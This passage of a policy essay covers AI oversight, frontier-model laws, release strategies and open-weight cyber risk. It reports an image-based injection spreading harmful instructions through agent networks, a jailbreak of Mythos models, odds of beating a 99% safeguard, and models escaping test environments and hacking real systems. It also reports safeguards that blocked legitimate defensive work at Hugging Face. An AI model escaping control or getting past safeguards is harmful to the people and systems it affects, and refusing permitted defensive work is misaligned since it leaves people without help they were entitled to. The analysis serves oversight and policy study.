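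Attacks can spread in a similar way. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one doctored image made an agent in a network of up to a million follow harmful instructions and pass them on. If the number of affected agents doubled each round, it would reach a million in 20 rounds. Such an attack spreads most easily among agents with the same weakness, so a shared base model increases the danger.

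The behaviour of a group can also depend on which model its members use. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, groups of agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and later generations could copy successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. These models are old, but the same test would work on current ones.

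Developers can't test every combination of models. Ten models can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, even before anyone varies their tools or instructions. A person can also combine individually safe models to do harm that none of them would do alone. Hammond and colleagues therefore want developers to test models in groups and monitor how whole networks behave after release. They say the most dramatic possibility, that a group of advanced agents develops goals or dangerous abilities of its own, is still speculative, and they found no clear real example of it.

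### General intelligence spread across many agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that AGI may instead first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. One agent might divide up the work on a financial report, a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. With enough specialists and a good way to find them, the group could handle almost any task, and it might reach that point without anyone noticing.

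Drexler expected a similar collection of services and thought it would be safer than one general agent. Tomašev and colleagues partly agree, because people can observe and restrict messages between agents more easily than a model's internal reasoning. But they think this safety has to be designed in, and they propose four layers of protection.

| Layer | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the market | Agents trade in a closed-off environment that pauses if activity surges | Agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world |
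| Safety of each agent | An agent must pass tests and have a reliable off switch | Safer agents may be slower and more expensive, so customers avoid them |
| Monitoring | Software looks for groups whose joint ability is rising fast | There may be too many interactions for people to check |
| Regulation | Owners are liable for harm and need insurance | Whoever runs the central systems could abuse them |

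Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge all these difficulties and say many of the measures are not yet fully developed. The layers must also fail independently to protect people well. If each layer misses 10% of dangerous events, four independent layers together miss one in 10,000, but four that fail on the same events still miss one in ten.

Monoculture could cause this, because the plan uses AI systems to monitor agents and judge their work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Tomašev and colleagues want independent organisations to supply the judges, but that would help little if the judges were built on the same base model as the agents.

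The plan also assumes that agents stay inside a market somebody controls. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which developed the idea of a closed-off economy for agents, contrasts it with the default, an agent economy that develops unplanned and is open to the human one. The OpenClaw agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking was already acting in the ordinary economy. No market operator can force someone running such an agent at home to join, though a bank or shop could refuse to deal with an agent that has no verified owner.

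The hypothesis that general ability will appear first in a patchwork is less certain than it was in 2025. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that year that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. By 2026 the best single models could finish a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Their economic argument for the hypothesis has held up better, since companies do send work to cheaper specialised models. Verified owners, reliable records and automatic pauses would also help against ordinary fraud and runaway spending, so they are worth trying even if the hypothesis is wrong.

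### How different models can protect each other

Comparing answers from different models can reveal mistakes even if the models' errors are far from independent. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong, and a person checks every question on which they disagree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.40, both models are wrong on 2.15% of questions. If they then give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as in one of the sets that Kim and colleagues studied, the person misses errors on about 1.3% of questions. That figure would be below 0.1% if the models were fully independent, but even with the correlated pair, the person catches about three-quarters of the first model's errors.

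Variety also limits the damage from a single fault. If a group of hospitals uses three unrelated base models and one turns out to have a serious weakness, the hospitals using the other two can carry on while the rest repair or replace theirs. Using different models doesn't necessarily mean accepting worse ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites evidence that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

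In practice, it is hard to know which models are really different. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A buyer would have gained almost nothing by using one to check the other. Models from different companies are not necessarily independent, but a buyer can test a pair by giving both the same few thousand questions and comparing their wrong answers.

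## What can be overseen at each tier

A buyer can compare two models' wrong answers without anyone's permission, but most other oversight depends on access that someone else controls. Only the developer of a frontier model can monitor it during training, and only the company hosting a model can see what its customers ask the model to do. If a model runs on its owner's laptop, outsiders may learn nothing about it until its actions affect them.

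### Where someone can intervene

People can prevent or limit harm from a model at six main points: training, testing before release, hosting, monitoring of use, the sector that uses it (such as medicine or banking), and liability after harm. The table lists who could act at each point and what they could see.

| Point of intervention | Closed frontier model | Specialised model on an open-weight base | Model that someone runs at home |
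|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer sees everything; evaluators see what it shows them | The base's developer sees pre-training, and the adapting company sees its own post-training | The developer, until it publishes the weights |
| Testing before release | The developer, invited evaluators and government institutes | The adapting company; outsiders can test the base if they know what it is | Anyone can test the published weights, but nobody checks the owner's version |
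| Hosting | The developer and its cloud partners can end all access | The adapting company or its hosting company can close the service | Only the owner can switch it off |
| Monitoring of use | The developer can look for misuse across all its customers | Whoever hosts the model sees the requests to that one product | Only the owner sees the requests |
| Sector | Regulators see the decisions and complaints of banks, hospitals and other users | The same regulators can inspect the company that uses the model | Banks, shops and websites see what the agent does to them |
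| Liability | Courts can order a rich, identifiable company to hand over records | Courts can reach the company that used the model, but perhaps not a foreign base developer | Courts can act if the victim can trace the owner |

The developer appears in most rows of the frontier column, so a regulator could learn much of what it needs from one company. For a specialised model, that information is split among two or three companies. Once a home model is released, almost nobody but its owner can act before harm occurs.

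Early intervention reaches more people. If Moonshot removes a dangerous behaviour from a base model before publishing it, every product built on that model benefits, whereas a lawsuit over one wrongly refused insurance claim helps one customer and perhaps warns others. But anyone intervening before release has to predict what the model might do, while an insurance regulator can examine decisions it has already made.

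### Laws that select models by size

Three American states and the European Union have laws aimed mainly at the largest models. They all use training compute to decide which models need the most attention, since a developer can calculate it before training starts.

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who has trained such a model is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a large frontier developer. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions on them.

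Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. These developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

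Developers must report critical safety incidents, but the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. They can redact trade secrets from what they publish, though they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law, but amendments in March brought it close to California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. SB 315 is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits, and it makes large developers give employees an anonymous way to report concerns (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

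| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models, on California's pattern | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Providers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue |
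| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Reports required | Without undue delay |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |

The state laws don't set a safety level that models must reach. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that even in Illinois, the auditors check whether a company has met its own standards. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one that made precise promises.

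The EU AI Act covers many more models. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, share information with companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats the use of 10²³ operations in training as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of open-source models can skip much of the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", one large enough to affect the whole EU market.

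The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, which the California law doesn't allow regulators to do.

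California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a provider of Anthropic's size up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion at that rate.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order from President Trump directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. While these laws stand, the three states have a lot of influence because they make up about 40% of the American AI market, by lawmakers' estimate (Dougherty, 2026).

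### An insurer that adapts a foreign model

Suppose an insurer with $2 billion in annual revenue downloads Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, post-trains it to assess claims, and uses it in the United States and Europe. The insurer meets California's revenue test, which counts all of a company's revenue, not only revenue from AI. But it has not trained a frontier model. By Epoch's estimate, training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of California's compute threshold. Neither California's frontier law nor New York's therefore gives Moonshot or the insurer any duties for this model.

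The answer would be less clear if the base model were larger. California counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, an insurer that lightly adapted a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would become a frontier developer. But the law also defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used, so the narrower reading seems more natural. New York's definition, as IRMI describes it, has a similar counting rule.

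Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Harvey's legal model, which took about 216,000 chip-hours, shows how much training that allows. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the total was

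216,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.8 × 10²³ operations

An insurer that trained Kimi K2.5 for that long would have used about 13% of the original compute, well below a third, so it would not become a provider. Moonshot would keep the provider's duties. If Moonshot had clearly excluded the EU when it released the model, a company that built it into a product for the EU market would take on those duties instead.

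If the insurer cannot find out or estimate how much compute Moonshot used, the guidelines set the limit at a third of a fixed threshold instead of a third of the original compute. For a base model without systemic risk, that threshold is 10²³, so the limit falls to 3.3 × 10²². The insurer's training uses more than 20 times that much. A company may therefore become a provider because its supplier published too little. The insurer's duties would cover only the modification, so it would not have to document Moonshot's original training.

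By its own figures, Cursor's further training for Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as training the base model. The total would be around 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough for the EU to presume systemic risk but below California's threshold. Cursor could still argue that a model trained so heavily for programming is no longer general-purpose.

Insurance rules matter most for the insurer. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional, not AI alone, to decide whether a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A regulator can have people reassess 500 refused claims, and this works equally well whether the model came from Moonshot or Meta. The EU AI Act has stricter rules for certain high-risk uses, including pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not claims handling.

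New York's Department of Financial Services will enforce the RAISE Act and already supervises insurers, which is an unusual combination. If a frontier developer reported a serious fault in a model, the department could ask insurers whether they used that model. The department would not get such a report about Kimi K2.5, which is too small for the Act to cover.

### Someone who runs a model at home

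A person who runs Muse Glimmer on a laptop and connects it to OpenClaw has no duties under any of these laws. The state laws apply to developers of much larger models, and the EU AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

Fine-tuning would rarely change this. A day's training on one data-centre chip, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, comes to about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Even the EU's lowest threshold for those who modify models is nearly a thousand times higher.

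Meta probably has no duties under SB 53 for Muse Glimmer either. A model of its size would need more than 550 trillion tokens of training text to reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California only encourages frontier developers to report incidents that involve models below the threshold. For an open-weight model above it, the 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, but a developer can't see what happens on a private computer.

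Ordinary law still applies to an agent's owner, who may be sued or prosecuted if the agent defrauds someone or breaks into an account. But the victim has to trace the owner first, and a court may struggle to decide whether the owner was careless or the model behaved in a way nobody could have expected.

### What outside reviewers learned at Anthropic

Oversight should be easiest at the top, where one company has the model, the records and the staff who trained it. Anthropic is a favourable case because it publishes reports on its models' risks and lets outsiders review them. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that it had missed. One limitation it listed was that the models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

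In October, METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from models as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

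The conditions of the review limit what anyone can conclude from it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

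METR got much more access for its next assessment, which looked at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but the public got less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep useful information from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

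METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also judged that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't check that judgement without the redacted evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

These reviews are better evidence about Anthropic's models than any company's own assurance, but they give little reason to think the tiers below are safe. A model that is safe mainly because it is not very capable becomes less safe as it improves. When open-weight models reach the next level of capability, a few months after frontier models do, there will be no central monitoring to compensate. An insurer that adapts an open-weight model is also unlikely to have a risk report like Anthropic's for METR to review.

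One advantage of open-weight models is that outsiders can test them as much as they like and publish everything they find, as the British and American government institutes did with Kimi K3. Outsiders can learn a lot about what the model does, but not about how its developer trained it, and they cannot withdraw it if the results are bad.

### The case for concentrating on frontier developers

Rules for frontier developers cover only a few companies, and those companies can afford to comply. They also tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argued. A regulator that learned about a new hacking ability before release could warn software companies and hospitals months before open-weight models gained the same ability, though it could never inspect everyone who later downloads those models.

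In November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed going much further than the state laws. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants federal legislation with five elements:

1. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's.
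4. Speed limits would prevent AI from improving itself without human control. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. The government could block training that was too risky.

METR's experience supports the third element most directly, because evaluators inside a company would depend less on the documents it chose to show them. The speed limits would cover how developers use a new model internally before anyone else has it, which the three state laws mostly leave to the developers. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

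Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping the rules for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes an unfavourable reception outside Anthropic.

This charge has some merit. Compliance is partly a fixed cost, so it favours large companies, as training costs do. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 4% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. Waiting periods that slow all the leading companies equally would also help keep them in their current order, with Anthropic near the front.

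Companies below the thresholds would pay nothing, and speed limits restrict whoever is ahead. If Moonshot didn't have to wait, it could use the extra 60 to 90 days to catch up. Evaluators with the same access as employees would also learn things that Anthropic has so far fought to keep secret.

The better evidence for capture is a draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that it also set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but pointed out that it had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed.

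Congress could adopt only part of the plan, requiring embedded evaluators but letting the state laws stand. Anthropic would get the scrutiny it requested but no exemption, which it also seemed to want. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest in such rules once Democrats take control in January, though the White House may resist.

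### What size thresholds miss

A compute threshold is a poor measure of danger. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as GPT-5 on Epoch's general index, but by Epoch's compute estimates the EU would presume systemic risk from GPT-5 and not from Kimi. By the same estimates, both models fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it has trained any other model above that threshold, but it would not owe California a report on GPT-5. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, so the model may be on either side of California's threshold.

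Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse because they need less training compute for their size. Even one as large as Muse Spark Open would need about 400 trillion tokens of training text to reach California's threshold. Distillation lowers the measured compute further, since the laws do not clearly include the compute that went into the teacher model. Narrow models trained on dangerous subjects, such as some biological design tools, can fall far below all of these thresholds.

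A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

California's legislators foresaw some of this in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations favour definitions based on compute over ones based on capability, which nobody can measure until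 the model exists.

One remedy is to use compute only to decide which models need testing first, and add others when tests show they are dangerous. The Commission's power to designate smaller models comes close to this. But that power depends on somebody testing those models, and a designation can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

The alternative is to regulate uses. A rule that a qualified person must review refused insurance claims applies whichever model the insurer uses, including one it trained from scratch. It also puts the duty on a company that understands insurance and has records to inspect. For most specialised models, this seems better than regulating the developer of the base model.

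Rules on how AI is used work much less well against people who ignore them. A ransomware gang won't register its model with a regulator, so the remaining protection is the target's own software updates and backups. The rules also miss a frontier developer that lets AI run its internal research, because it isn't in any regulated sector. Only the developer's staff and the evaluators it lets in can see that research.

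## Who gets which model, and when

After training a model, a developer can keep it for its own staff, publish the weights for everyone, or do something in between. This decision determines who can use the model and whether anyone can monitor, withdraw or repair it later.

### From internal use to open weights

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes release as a range of six levels instead of a choice between open and closed: fully closed, staged, hosted, API access, downloadable and fully open. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) had made a related proposal that developers let people use a powerful model through a service that limits what they can do with it, instead of handing out copies.

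The options that matter most today are these:

| Release option | What the developer can monitor | What it can withdraw | How it can repair a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Everything its staff and their agents do with the model | All use | Retrain or restrict the model before outsiders have it |
| Vetted partners | The partners' requests, unless a contract keeps them private | One partner's access, or everyone's | Change the model and warn each partner directly |
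| Monitored public service | Requests from all customers | Single accounts, or the whole service | Update the model or its filters for everybody at once |
| Customer post-training on the developer's servers | The training data and the requests to each custom version | Any custom version | Repair the base, then retrain and retest each custom version |
| Open weights | Almost nothing | Nothing that people have already downloaded | Publish a better version and hope that people install it |

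Internal use is the most restricted option, but it isn't always safe. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) recalls that over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing the goal they had been given.

Customer post-training is risky even though the weights stay with the developer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues used a service of this kind to remove most of GPT-3.5's refusals. They also found that even harmless training data weakened the model's refusals. A developer therefore has to test each custom version as well as screen the customer's data.

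### How developers released their models in 2026

Anthropic used several of these options in turn for its Mythos models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) covers a post in which Amodei said the company had trained a Mythos-class model by February and kept it from the public for about four months. Only a small number of partners could use it, to strengthen their cyber defences, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Amodei said the wait had given many companies time to prepare.

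On 9 June, Anthropic launched two Mythos-class models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with new safeguards against misuse (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, 2026). Later that month, the company withdrew both models worldwide after a US export control order (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). The order followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.

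The models were back by 1 July with a new classifier, a separate program that looks for misuse. It blocks that jailbreak "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Release, withdrawal and repair took 22 days in all. This would not have worked with open weights, because people would have kept the version that was easy to jailbreak.

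If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But a provider that hosts the model can see the blocked attempts. If it closes the account after five of them, the attacker's chance falls to about 5%. Attackers can open more accounts, so the provider also has to recognise when several accounts belong to the same person.

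Vetting partners doesn't keep everyone else out either. Lambert points out in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that users of the chat service Discord got into Mythos without permission during its most limited test. Anthropic could at least revoke their access.

OpenAI has also released some models to trusted partners first. The Effective Altruism Forum post *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export* mentions GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity version that users need approval to access. Lambert says OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a few companies.

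In November, Amodei announced further delays at Anthropic. The company paused general release of new frontier models because, according to a passage Johnson quotes, its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Separately, it postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this does not affect the models customers already have.

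Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait applies while only the developer has the model, a stage that most arguments about release ignore. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a forecasting model to estimate that if developers kept to the wait throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

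Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay those milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. The forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that the wait matters more than the pretraining delay, which Lifland expects to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Häggström (2026) was much less impressed in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

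In October, Meta launched the closed model Muse Wonder and, three days later, published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience observes that Meta now has one model to sell and one to give away. A developer can thus decide separately for each model whether to release its weights, as Meta did by keeping its most capable model closed and publishing another.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety post-training because its weights would be public, and says the model met the release thresholds in its own framework. Meta released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". If the model were only hosted, Meta could still act on criticism of the report, but because others already have the weights, the report can only help people prepare for the model.

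### What a release adds to existing risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that decisions about open weights should depend on marginal risk. This is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, older software or a search engine:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

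Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing the marginal risk of open models has six steps. An assessor names a specific threat, describes the existing risk and the defences against it, and looks for evidence that the model adds to that risk. The assessor then asks how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to the research available in 2024, they found too little evidence to measure the marginal risk.

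How much harm a release adds depends heavily on what is already public. Suppose criminals break into 30 companies a month with existing tools, and a new open-weight model would raise that to 50. The release adds 20 break-ins a month. If a competitor has already published a model that raises the number to 48, the same release adds only two. If the competitor will publish that model in three months, the release adds 60 break-ins over those three months and two a month afterwards.

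Applying a marginal-risk rule to each developer separately can therefore let the total risk grow. If ten companies in a row each publish a model that adds two break-ins a month, the monthly total rises by 20, though each company can truthfully call its own contribution small. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare each release with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest competing model.

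By this measure, Muse Spark Open probably added little to the risk of cyberattacks. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) calls it the strongest American open-weight model by some margin, but still behind the best Chinese ones, which anyone could already download. It may, however, have given attackers more privacy. Kimi K3 needs a data-centre server, and whoever rents one out may notice what it is doing, while Muse Spark Open runs on two desktops.

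### The evidence on cyberattacks

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, much of it written for "red teams", who test an organisation's defences by attacking them with permission. The agency says attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

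The NCSC also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The marginal risk is still not negligible, because the agency found that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Suppose a gang has $10,000 and succeeds against 1% of its targets. If each attack costs $500, it can attack 20 companies and will usually break into none. If AI cuts the cost to $5, the gang can attack 2,000 companies and expect to break into 20 of them with the same methods.

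It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from open weights. Removing open models would have changed nothing if all the attackers had used resold access to closed models. If they had all used open models, some would have given up without them and others would have found a reseller, whose accounts a developer can trace and close. The marginal risk of open weights is therefore smaller than the whole rise, but probably not zero, because without them attackers would have to use services that can detect them.

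Epoch AI described a more specific risk in October, when an open-weight model turned published security fixes into attacks. Skilled people could already do this, but the model added to the risk by making it cheaper and available to people with less skill. A second open-weight model with the same ability would add much less.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar view from Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC. He blamed the danger on vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". By December the NCSC was also warning about closed models, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says the progress of frontier models changes the calculation for every organisation.

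### Arguments about open weights near the frontier

The announcement of Mythos in April led to calls to restrict open-weight models before one matched it. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert replied that people had expected disaster from open models after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both scares had passed. He admitted that this case was harder, because attacks on computer systems are a present danger, and that publishing the weights of sufficiently capable models might become "morally grey".

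He replied, in part, that few attackers could afford to run such a model. He guessed that it might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. The cost has turned out to be a weak barrier. Kimi K3, which has completed the same simulated attack as Mythos, fits on one server of newer chips. With eight chips at an assumed $5 an hour each, the server costs about $960 a day.

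Attackers don't need a whole server either, because hosting companies sell access to open models by the token. AISI paid little more than a dollar for a full-length test run using an open model. The price of hardware still pushes attackers towards hosting companies, which could look for misuse as closed developers do, although an attacker can choose a company that doesn't.

Lambert also called it "a total blessing" that open models reproduced a closed laboratory's capabilities 6 to 18 months later, because the delay left time to study the danger. He later judged that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview about six and a half months after Anthropic had trained Mythos, near the bottom of that range.

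The argument against a national ban has held up better. Lambert made it in July, when the White House was reportedly considering an executive order on open models. Under an American ban, criminals could still download models from countries where they remain legal. American companies would obey the ban, so defenders would lose tools that attackers kept. He thought that only a global agreement could limit open models and that governments were not close to one.

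In *Open models recap*, Florian Brand told Lambert about a case that month in which an AI agent tried to break into Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff asked GPT and Claude to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used GLM, a less capable open model. This is a strong argument for giving defenders a model that will help them, but a weaker one for open weights, because a trusted-access programme with fewer restrictions could have given Hugging Face a better model.

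Many companies would also lose something useful. Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to AI models, reports that the share of its traffic going to open-weight models rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Most of this is presumably ordinary work that companies want done cheaply. The withdrawal of the Mythos models in June gave companies another reason to use open-weight models, because nobody can cut off a copy they run themselves. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the withdrawal led businesses and governments to look for more dependable access.

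Microsoft organised a letter defending open weights, which 235 companies signed in July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's claim that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting to ban its competitors. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that he had "never advocated" a ban (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

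The letter is right that closed models can fail, as the Discord users showed. But a developer can reverse a bad hosted release within weeks and can't reverse an open one at all. This is the main reason to treat open release near the frontier more cautiously, even for people who think open models do more good than harm overall.

### A middle course

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wants developers to open each model only as far as they can show is safe. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes that most models remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but was valuable to science, the developer would let only approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people could run experiments on it in a sandbox that prevents them from copying the weights. Some models might be too dangerous to share in either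 of these ways.

Approved downloads have the same weakness as medical data, since a single leak is enough to make either public. If 100 research groups each had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. Sandboxes avoid this problem, but researchers can study the model only in ways the sandbox permits. Sandboxes seem the better choice for the most dangerous models.

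The larger difficulty is that CFG's plan needs nearly every capable developer to take part. CFG acknowledges that one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. It proposes that government institutes agree on common tests and thresholds, but these would have to cover Chinese developers to have much effect. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, which suggests there is some hope of this, but Z.ai set the terms of that delay itself.

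CFG doesn't expect licences to help much. It cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

### Safeguards that stay with the weights

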